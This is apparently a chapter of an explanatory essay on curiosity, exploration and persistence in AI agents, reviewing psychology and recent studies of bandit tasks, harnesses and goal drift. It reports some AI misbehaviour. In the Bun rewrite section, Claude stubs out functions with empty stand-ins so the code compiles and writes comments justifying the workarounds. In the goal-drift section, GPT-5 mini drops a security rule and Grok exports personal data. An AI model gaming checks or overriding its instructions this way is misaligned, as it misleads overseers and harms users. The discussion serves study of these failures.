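A rat that has just eaten will still explore a new cage, even with no obvious need to satisfy and no reward for exploring. Psychologists attribute such behaviour to curiosity, but they disagree about what a curious animal seeks. An agent that opens one file after another might also be curious, or it might be repeating a habit from training or following a prompt that tells it to look around. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what a curious agent would choose.

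### Novelty, competence and learning

In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave monkeys a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys got no reward for opening it, but they kept working at it over twelve days and became skilful. When the experimenters later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys did worse. The experimenters concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, alongside hunger and thirst.

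Robert White thought this stretched the idea of a drive too far, because opening a hasp doesn't give a monkey anything it lacks. In 1959, he proposed that animals and children seek *competence*, the ability to affect their surroundings. A baby who finds that a rattle makes a noise will shake it again, harder and softer, to see what happens.

Daniel Berlyne studied what attracts attention. In his experiments, rats spent more time on a new object than on familiar ones. He treated curiosity as a drive that new or puzzling things arouse and exploration reduces.

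The trouble with novelty is that there is no end to it. Every patch of gravel has a new arrangement of stones, but few people spend their lives studying gravel. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on robots that choose their own activities, argued in the 2000s that what attracts a learner is *learning progress*. An activity is interesting while the learner's predictions about it are getting better:

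$$\text{progress} = \text{earlier error} - \text{recent error}$$

Suppose an agent can watch three displays and tries to predict what each will show next. The table gives the share of wrong predictions in four successive blocks.

| Display | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows 7, as the agent already knows | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shows a random six-digit number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
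| Follows a hidden rule | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

An agent that wanted novelty would watch the random numbers forever, because almost every one is new, and so would an agent that wanted surprise. An agent that wanted learning progress would watch the display with the hidden rule, where its error falls by 40 percentage points from one block to the next, and would lose interest during the fourth block.

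Programmers often get a learning agent to explore by giving it a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ when it sees something for the $N$th time. The bonus is 1 for the first sighting, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The random display would earn the agent nearly 1 every time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a similar trap, an alarm with a display that varies without revealing anything about the world. Over a long enough run, the agent earns a larger bonus by keeping the display going than by carrying out an inspection.

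An agent that is curious in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense therefore chooses what to do by how much it can expect to learn. It drops a task it has mastered, even if it reliably succeeds at it, and it drops noise, however new. An agent acting from habit would stay with the mastered task, while one that only liked novelty would stay with the noise. The island in the previous section had nothing like the random display, so the experiments that agents ran there don't show whether they wanted to learn something or just to do something new.

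### Choosing between slot machines

Most research on exploration uses the *multi-armed bandit*, a task named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward from the chosen option. The player can stick with the best option so far for its immediate reward, or try another that may turn out to be better.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people who played a version with two machines. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, so in some games the player had tried one machine three times and the other once. The player then had either one free choice or six. People were more likely to start with the less familiar machine when they had six choices, because they had later choices in which to use what they learned.

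People's first free choices were also less predictable in the long games. A standard model of choice predicted 73.2% of them correctly, compared with 80.7% in the short games. Neural networks fitted people's behaviour better overall, but the gap between short and long games was similar, so some of this exploration seems to be truly random.

A player who cared only about points would also explore more when there were more choices to come. A bandit task can therefore show whether an agent gathers information when it is useful, but it can't establish the stronger claim that the agent seeks information for its own sake.

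A well-known algorithm called UCB1 clears that bar by giving each option a score:

$$U = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the option's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. Suppose that after 20 plays, option A has averaged 0.6 over 16 tries and option B has averaged 0.5 over 4 tries. A scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 and B scores 0.5 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the algorithm tries B again, although A has the higher average payoff.

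Early language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) that GPT-4 explored reliably in only one of the setups they tried, where the prompt summarised past results and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a broad objective often settled on a poor option early, apparently because they didn't infer that they needed to explore.

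Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined the problem in Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten options and 50 turns, the two larger models tried only 6.5 options on average, and the smallest tried four. The models usually found an option with a fairly high reward within ten turns and stayed with it. The smallest model also strongly tended to copy. When the transcript contained many repetitions of one option, it chose that option 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

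Not knowing which option to pick doesn't fully explain this greedy behavior. The researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right option 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it chose the best option it had already tried almost three times as often as the option with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning on the payoffs partly fixed the problem. The smallest model's coverage of the options dropped at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than before. The model also copied the most frequent option less often. Exploration led to higher payoffs, so rewarding the payoffs made exploration more common, as we would expect from learned incentives.

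### Do reasoning models explore better?

Reasoning at length before each choice helps newer models with some kinds of exploration more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two bandit tasks that people had already done. In a task with two options and stable payoffs, reasoning raised the models' deliberate exploration of uncertain options to the human level. People still explored more effectively than the models in a task with four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds.

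Collecting evidence and drawing a conclusion from it are different skills, and a score on a bandit task reflects both. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated them with a four-button game. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons hidden in any round. The player then names the biased button and is scored only on that answer.

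The 46 people who completed the study were right about 61% of the time, as was the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from bad button choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to gather.

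The models' weakness at collecting evidence looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of effort. One OpenAI model with public weights used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on a round of collecting evidence, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

It also isn't quite a lack of curiosity, because an agent drawn to the buttons it knew least about would do badly in this game. The best button to press is whichever is already most likely to be the biased one. For example, a single red light from button A raises the chance that A is biased from 25% to 37.5%, so the player should press A again.

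The words in a prompt can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice among three options and changed only the options' names. It measured regret, which is 0 if the model always chooses the best option and 1 if it always chooses the worst. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 with a regret of 0.15. When the task was to recommend clothing and the names suggested the wrong item, its regret rose to 0.56. In the same comparison, Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.16 to 0.86.

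Each condition had only ten runs, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss. A model that predicts a particular item will do well may never try the others. That prediction came from training and was triggered by the names, so neither training nor the prompt alone explains the failure. Adding a warning about misleading names and the sentence "Make sure to explore" led the models to try more options. This helped when the names were misleading but usually lowered scores when they were accurate, because there was less to discover.

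Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when all payoffs were negative, even though the gaps between options were the same. The researchers suggest that this is because negative scores are usually bad in the text that models learn from, so a model that sees −25 expects that something better is available. The behavior could also look like a drive to keep searching until the score is acceptable. To test for such a drive, the researchers could give the agent a large debt or surplus at the start and leave every payoff unchanged.

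The strongest current models have gone well beyond these results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The model can therefore explore an unfamiliar environment when winning requires it. But finishing in as few moves as possible leaves little room for detours, so the results are weak evidence of what the model would investigate if nothing depended on it.

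### When the player chooses the goal

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game that comes closer to testing curiosity. The player can brew six potions, each from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After a short practice, the player has 144 rounds of free play. In each round, the player chooses a potion and a sequence of ingredients, then sees whether the flask fills. At the end, the player takes a surprise test on every recipe. The 175 human players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so their efforts to learn them were probably intrinsically motivated.

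The researchers ran a text version 50 times with each of five models, including Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. They measured the range of chosen goals by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion $i$. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, one who divides the rounds equally between two potions scores 0.69, and one who chooses all six equally often scores 1.79.

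| Player | Correct in free rounds | Correct in the test | Repeated the last goal | Entropy of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and made that potion repeatedly. It filled more flasks than people did but learned much less, since knowing one of the six recipes gives a score of just 17% on the test. An agent motivated by learning progress would do the opposite, because it can learn nothing more from making a potion that always works.

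Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more strangely. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list more often than any other, though it usually failed to make it. Neither success nor learning can explain this choice. It may have started with the first option and then copied its own earlier choices, which the prompt listed in full. Failure alone doesn't explain the repetition, because Claude's range of goals was just as narrow in a version where acrobatic moves replaced the potions and it succeeded 45% of the time.

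Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything and had a range close to the human one. All the models read the same instructions, so the contrast between Gemini and GPT-5 must come largely from the models, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 explored less. Its entropy fell to 0.04, and it succeeded in 99% of its free rounds. The same request raised Gemini's entropy to 1.70 and Qwen's to 0.73. Reasoning seems to help a model do what it already tended to do, which for GPT-5 was to keep filling flasks.

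Telling GPT-5 that it was a student taking part for course credit also made little difference. The researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a website like the one the people had used. It chose the same goal again 84% of the time and often repeated recipes that had already failed.

No model matched people's behaviour as a whole. On a combined set of measures, runs of every model were further from the nearest person than people were from one another. Runs of the same model also tended to be alike, while people varied more, with some learning every recipe and others hardly any.

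One weakness of the comparison is that the instructions never state what counts as playing well. They explain how to fill a flask, so a model might reasonably treat filling flasks as the task and keep using the one recipe it has. Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's repetition reward hacking, but there was no score for it to exploit. People could also repeat an easy potion but mostly didn't, perhaps because making 144 identical potions would bore them.

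Two changes would make the experiment more informative. Telling GPT-5 to learn every recipe would show whether it can. Adding a seventh potion that succeeds at random would match the random display. A player guided by learning progress should try this potion for a while and then give up on it. Gemini's behaviour fits such a player, but also one that works through a list.

### Inventing something to do

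The potion game offers only six goals. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people and GPT-4o to make up their own. They had to imagine a room with 25 or 32 household items and invent at least three tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. Some rooms also had another person in them.

The tasks people invented reflected their values. Those who valued change over tradition came up with tasks that independent raters found more novel and more fun. When the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's values and thinking style and asked it to invent tasks, its tasks didn't show the human pattern.

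GPT-4o's tasks also differed from people's in subject. With the profiles, 74% were mental or artistic, such as composing music. Only 5% concerned relaxation or the household, compared with 32% of people's tasks. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, but only 24% of GPT-4o's did.

Even so, the raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. The raters saw all 575 human tasks but only GPT-4o's first task for each profile, so people's third and fourth ideas could lower their scores. Lu and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences favours ideas that sound exciting over resting or tidying up.

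The result illustrates that novel output is weak evidence of curiosity. GPT-4o never had to play the games it invented, so it had no chance to get bored with one or learn from it. A model can write an unusual game because the prompt asks for a game, whereas a person who invents a pillow fight may be looking forward to it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may invent different games.

### Research that stops early

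Two of the research agents mentioned earlier finished after using less than half of their budget, even though curiosity ought to be most useful in research.

One possible reason is that failure is often harder to notice in research than in a game. When a move in a game doesn't work, the level stays unfinished and the player has to try something else. But the first draft of an analysis can look finished even when it has missed the interesting question. A model that overrates its draft then has no reason to write another, even if it has a drive to find things out.

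Training may also encourage agents to stop early. If a grader accepts the first adequate answer, a second line of enquiry takes time but adds no reward. An early stop alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is poor judgement or a learned habit. Researchers could test this by showing the model someone else's better analysis before it decides whether to continue. If it recognised that analysis as better but still kept its own, poor judgement couldn't be the whole explanation.

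### Paying models to explore

Developers can also reward exploration directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many recent methods for adding an exploration bonus to reinforcement learning for language models. Some reward a model for being less certain about its next word. Others reward answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones, or text that produces unfamiliar activity inside the network.

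*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a simple version for an agent that answers questions by looking up paragraphs:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.1 \times R_{\text{explore}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{explore}}$ is 1 if no other attempt in the same training batch retrieved the same set of paragraphs. A correct answer therefore earns 1.1 with a unique set of paragraphs and 1 with a shared set, while a wrong answer with a unique set earns 0.1. The 0.1 matters most on hard problems, because when every attempt fails, training can still favour those that retrieved a unique set.

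When Schmied and colleagues trained a model with such a bonus, one point for each option it tried for the first time, the share of options it tried rose from 50% to 70%, and it lost fewer points than a model trained on payoffs alone. This is the clearest case of a curiosity-like disposition with a known origin, because the researchers added the incentive deliberately.

But a bonus isn't always needed. The agent that looked up paragraphs expanded the range of problems it could solve more when trained without the bonus than with it. The comparison is uneven, since a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The original model already searched in 40 to 45 different ways per problem, so a bonus had little to add.

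Most of these methods reward novelty or uncertainty, so they can fail in the same way as the agent watching random numbers. The paragraph bonus would reward an agent for retrieving irrelevant pages that no other attempt had retrieved. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing sentences to which it assigns low probability, and these can be nonsense. The method caps this bonus at a fraction of the task reward, which keeps the model from giving up correct answers for strange ones. But the bonus still rewards improbable sentences whether or not the model learns anything from them.

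The disposition that the bonus strengthened remains after training, when the bonus is gone. The game with one or six free choices could show what that disposition is. A model that had learned when information is useful would try unfamiliar options mainly in the six-choice games, as people do. A model that had only learned to prefer unfamiliar options would choose them just as often when it had a single choice and couldn't use what it found out.

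## Why do agents keep going, and why do they stop?

Once an agent has found a promising approach, it may need hundreds of steps to finish the job. Some agents quit within minutes, while others keep repeating something that has stopped working. Psychologists have studied both problems in people, and two of their theories help explain why agents keep going and why they stop.

### Goals and gaps

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people usually achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when asked to do their best. In 1975, Latham and James Baldes published a study of logging-truck drivers who had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After the company set a goal of 94%, loads rose to about 90%, without any extra pay. A driver told only to do his best can decide that 60% is good enough, but a specific goal rules that out. In Locke and Latham's theory, difficult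 goals also make people work harder, persist longer and look for better methods. Goals have these effects only if people accept them, are able to reach them and can see how they are doing.

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier explain sustained effort with a feedback loop like a thermostat's. A person compares the present state $x$ with the goal $g$, acts to reduce the gap, and compares again:

$$e = g - x$$

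The behaviour continues while the gap $e$ is above zero. A second loop tracks how fast the gap is closing. If progress is slower than expected, the person considers the chances of success. People who still expect to succeed try harder, while others may give up.

Suppose a programmer has 20 failing tests and fixes 8 of them with four edits. At two tests per edit, the other 12 should take six more edits. If the next three edits fix nothing, that forecast no longer holds, and the programmer has to try a new method, settle for a smaller goal or quit.

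The gap between the current state and the goal resembles the deficit in Hull's theory of drives, but the goal doesn't have to come from the body. An employer or a line in a prompt can set it.

### The same loop in a coding agent

In the billing example, the goal is the correct date and the present state is the date that the function returns. The test, which is code outside the model, measures the gap between the two. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model responds with an edit.

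Usually no such code measures progress. For example, after nine failed edits, the model has to work out from the transcript whether a tenth is likely to help. An agent can therefore have a reliable first loop but almost no second loop.

The harness, the prompt and training all affect whether an agent keeps going. The harness calls the model again after each tool result, and it may also retry failed commands, store notes, set a time limit, or send a message such as "continue" when the model tries to finish. The prompt can state when to stop. Training affects whether the model tries a new approach after an error or repeats the same one.

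*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) lists completion decisions among the things a harness controls, so the model doesn't always decide when a run ends. Runs can also end at the wrong time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, distinguishes stopping before the task is complete from continuing after giving the final answer.

### What changes with a different harness?

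*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a manager and an auditor to an existing coding agent and keeps an explicit record of the task's state. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the pass rate on a set of long computer tasks from 51.8% to 80.7%. On a harder set, the rate rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%. On 34 tasks from the harder set, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 with these additions, up from 7. An auditor can catch mistakes as well as prevent early stops, so persistence may account for only part of these gains.

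In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) changed only the check that decides whether an agent may finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash did small artificial jobs, such as looking up figures and adding them. Half the runs began with incomplete but fixable work. In one version, a fairly permissive critic program decided whether the agent was done. In the other, the agent had to submit a certificate listing the evidence and calculation behind each part of its answer. Code then repeated the calculation and sent the agent back to work if anything was missing or wrong.

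Agents stopped too early in 40 of the 66 incomplete runs with the permissive critic and in none with the certificate. The zero is expected because the check blocks exactly the kind of ending that Liu counted. The completion counts are more informative. Agents with the certificate properly finished 97 of all 132 runs, compared with 92 for the others. Preventing an early stop doesn't give an agent a way to make progress, although these agents also had only four decisions per run, at most, to find one.

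A stricter check can also keep an agent working after it has finished. When a language model read the whole record to check whether the agent was done, it let agents stop too early in only 18 of the 66 incomplete runs, but it also kept them working in 21 of the 66 runs where the work was already complete.

The harness also provides memory. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tests agents on 134 tasks that each allow at least 12 hours of work, found that agents do better with one continuous run than with independent restarts. A restarted agent may repeat failures that it has no record of.

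Improvements to a harness may help with only one kind of task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) had a program revise a harness based on an agent's behaviour on three tasks. The new harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

### Can a prompt tell an agent when to stop?

Zhang and colleagues gave agents a secretly broken search tool and directly compared a rule in the prompt with the same rule in the harness. The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. In one version they wrote it into the prompt, and in another they had the harness enforce it by removing every option except answering.

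They also needed to know whether agents stopped because of the evidence or just because time had passed. They therefore compared runs at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

If an agent answers 40% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, $\Delta$ is 0.3. An agent that always stops at a fixed step scores 0. A negative score means the agent is more likely to answer when it has already found something useful.

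| Model | No rule | Step limit stated | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Two of the four models partly followed the written rule. The other two answered early, regardless of what they had found. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on that count either. The scores in the last column are high by design, but putting the rule in the harness also led to more correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over several patterns of tool failure, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

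Stating the step limit made the three smaller models treat it as a deadline. With a limit of eight steps, they typically answered at the eighth. With a limit of sixteen, they typically answered at the sixteenth and made about twice as many searches with the broken tool, without getting more answers right. In Carver and Scheier's terms, these agents detected their lack of progress, but this didn't affect what they did next.

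Reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop sooner but not more sensibly. With reasoning on, it stopped calling a broken tool and answered from memory on 97% of questions, compared with 11% with reasoning off. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model often answered before it had received any real results.

Reinforcement learning on search tasks didn't teach models when to stop either. Search-R1, which was trained this way, used up its whole budget on 45% of the questions where its tool was broken. If the training reward depends only on the final answer, a few pointless searches don't lower it.

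### Who quits in the same harness?

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in the same harness on 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task began with something that worked badly, such as a slow program, and the agent had to improve it as much as it could. Scores ran from 0 to 1. Matching a human expert's solution earned 0.5 on tasks where large improvements in speed or similar measures were possible, and 1 on tasks where quality had a natural limit.

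Claude Opus 4.6 had an average score of 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.50 and GPT-5.4 0.36. The best agents kept measuring, editing and measuring again, and this predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. Some agents stopped after a brief look around, and others used all their time without producing a valid solution.

The harness was the same for every model, so the models must differ in how they respond to it. It is less clear that persistence caused the high scores. An agent that has just made a program twice as fast has more reason to look for another improvement than one whose edits keep failing. But quitting did limit what agents achieved in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, where a prompt to continue often led to further progress.

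Goal-setting theory suggests another reason for the early stops. The agents never saw the expert's solution, so their goal was close to "do your best". An agent that has made a program 20% faster can't tell that an expert made it ten times faster, and may reasonably think it has finished. If the early quitters worked longer when given a specific target, the task description would be part of the problem. If they still quit, training would be the more likely cause.

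### Carrying on with a failing plan

Agents also waste a lot of work on runs that are going to fail. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated during a task whether they could still finish it, and the harness ended the run as soon as a model judged that it couldn't. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most, but the rule also wrongly ended 6.6% of its runs. The models often predicted fairly well that they would fail, but kept working until the harness stopped them.

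Signs of failure also appear inside the network. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a run would fail from the model's activations in the first few rounds. They set the cut-off so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue. Checking at several rounds saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. As with the maze agent, being able to read this information from the network doesn't mean that the model uses it.

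Stopping at the right time is hard even for an agent that tracks its progress well. In *EdgeBench*, the average of the best scores so far closely followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the agents would eventually reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time they need to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. If $\beta$ is 1 and the halfway point comes after an hour, the agents reach 67% of the maximum after two hours, 80% after four and 89% after eight. Each doubling of time brings a smaller gain, so stopping eventually makes sense.

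But the curve is smooth only when averaged over many tasks. On single tasks, agents sometimes made no progress for a long time and then suddenly broke through. An agent that quit whenever progress slowed would miss these breakthroughs, and an observer can't always tell whether persisting is useful until the run is over.

Persistence can waste computing, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it also gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

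### Eleven days on Bun

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, each looping over a list of jobs, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

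| Part of the system | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Sumner | Chose to translate everything at once, worked out the translation rules with Claude, read the results, had the loops changed when they went wrong, and decided when to merge |
| Harness | Handed out the jobs, passed each change to two reviewers and a fixer, and moved on to the next job |
| Compiler and tests | Produced the list of remaining errors and showed when a stage was complete |
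| Model | Translated files, fixed errors, reviewed other copies' work, and edited the loops when Sumner asked |

Throughout the project, the remaining gap could be measured by counting errors or failing tests. At one stage, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 copies. When the full test suite first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 still failed, and a day and a half after that everything passed on Linux. The final goal was very specific, as Locke and Latham recommend. Every test had to pass on all six platforms, and nobody could skip or delete one.

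Specific goals can also encourage shortcuts. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car mechanics a target of $147 in sales per hour, and some charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Similarly, when Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds.

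Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem disappeared within hours. The model hadn't changed, so the shortcuts depended at least partly on the instructions. He ran no comparison without the new rule, but the timing suggests the rule was the likely cause.

The tests measured only the part of the gap they covered. After the merge, users and developers found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team fixed them. In one case, a line of code that ran in every version of the Zig program didn't run in the released version of the Rust one.

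We can learn little from the 11 days about how long a single copy of Claude would persist. The list of errors was stored outside the model, so a new copy could take the next job without knowing about the previous ones. If one copy gave up on an error, that error would still be in the compiler's output the next time the loop ran. The model still had to be good enough to fix most errors, and Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. But the work continued mainly because of the lists and loops, and because Sumner kept repairing them.

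### Losing the goal

Bun's tests kept the goal fixed, but many agents have only a sentence in the system prompt stating their goal, and they may stop following it as a run gets longer. Researchers call this *goal drift*.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agent then received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's original goal, compared with an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

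When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", so the prompt clearly matters. Training may explain why the agents gave up the profit goal more easily than the emissions goal, but the emails for one goal may also have been more persuasive than those for the other.

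In another experiment, the agents first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the main one. The longer they had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one, possibly because it was now far back in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the phase but replaced the agents' own actions with random text. The more of this text there was, the more the agents drifted.

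This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour and hadn't simply lost track of the goal, though most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. This explanation also fits the runs in which GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts to a quantity it was supposed to hold steady.

Newer models resist pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the first experiment with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the stated goal. The weights and instructions were the same as before, so the transcript caused the drift. In a similar simulation of a hospital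 emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect also depends on the setting.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. The actions of the models that failed to switch could look like determination, but the prompt no longer contained the goal they were pursuing.

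Agents can also drift back towards what training rewarded. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code favoured keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule.

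The comments triggered the change in GPT-5 mini, but they don't explain why it went in only one direction. That is probably because developers train models to write secure code. Grok drifted the other way on privacy and exported personal data after comments argued that it would be useful. The study covered only three models with ten runs per condition, which is too few to establish how common these patterns are.

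Agents can also lose track of the goal on long tasks because they have to divide the work into parts. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. For example, an agent assigned to check answers may reject good ones because it puts its own role ahead of the task.

### What is left without the loop?

If the harness doesn't call the model again, the run ends after one reply. The model can then persist only within that reply, as when models kept reasoning about number puzzles they couldn't solve.

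In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tested an agent on puzzle games with and without a plan that the harness stored and consulted at every step. With the stored plan, the agent never abandoned its course. Without it, the abandonment rate was 100% in the two runs where he could measure it, but he compared the agent's moves with a plan that it had never seen and could hardly have followed. The agent also didn't complete any levels in 52 runs across all versions of the harness. These results show that the stored plan controlled the agent's moves, but not that the model alone lacks persistence.

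A simple calculation helps with the more common case, in which the harness keeps returning tool results but never urges the model to go on. Suppose that each time the harness calls the model, the model requests another tool with probability $p$ and otherwise finishes. The expected number of calls is then

$$N = \frac{1}{1 - p}$$

If the probability $p$ that the model continues after each call is 0.9, a run lasts 10 calls on average. If $p$ is 0.99, it lasts 100. A small difference in what training taught the model to do at each step can therefore make one agent work ten times as long as another. But a harness that sends "continue" the first nine times the model tries to finish would also stretch the shorter run to about 100 calls. An observer couldn't tell from the length alone which had happened.

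In reality $p$ changes during a run, and an extra call doesn't always mean extra work. On the simulated island, some agents answered each request to continue with a single full stop. Removing such messages would have shortened those runs without losing any effort.

In *AutoLab*, agents in the same harness ranged from those that kept improving their work to those that quit almost at once, which suggests that some models can retain a good deal of persistence and others very little. The persistence that remains is mainly a tendency to try again after a setback while the goal and the setback are still in the transcript. A job like the Bun port outlasts any single transcript, so something outside the model has to keep the list of unfinished work and start the next copy of the model.

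## Do the goals belong to the agent?

Jarred Sumner wanted Bun rewritten in Rust, and copies of Claude translated it. The causes of that work are fairly clear, but knowing all of them wouldn't settle whether the goal was Claude's or only Sumner's. Similarly, a lawyer may fight hard to win a case even though the client chose its aim and will collect the damages.

It helps to ask separately whether an agent has goals, where they came from, and who benefits when it pursues them. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest, for example, pursues a goal that came from the evolution of warblers, but the cuckoo benefits.

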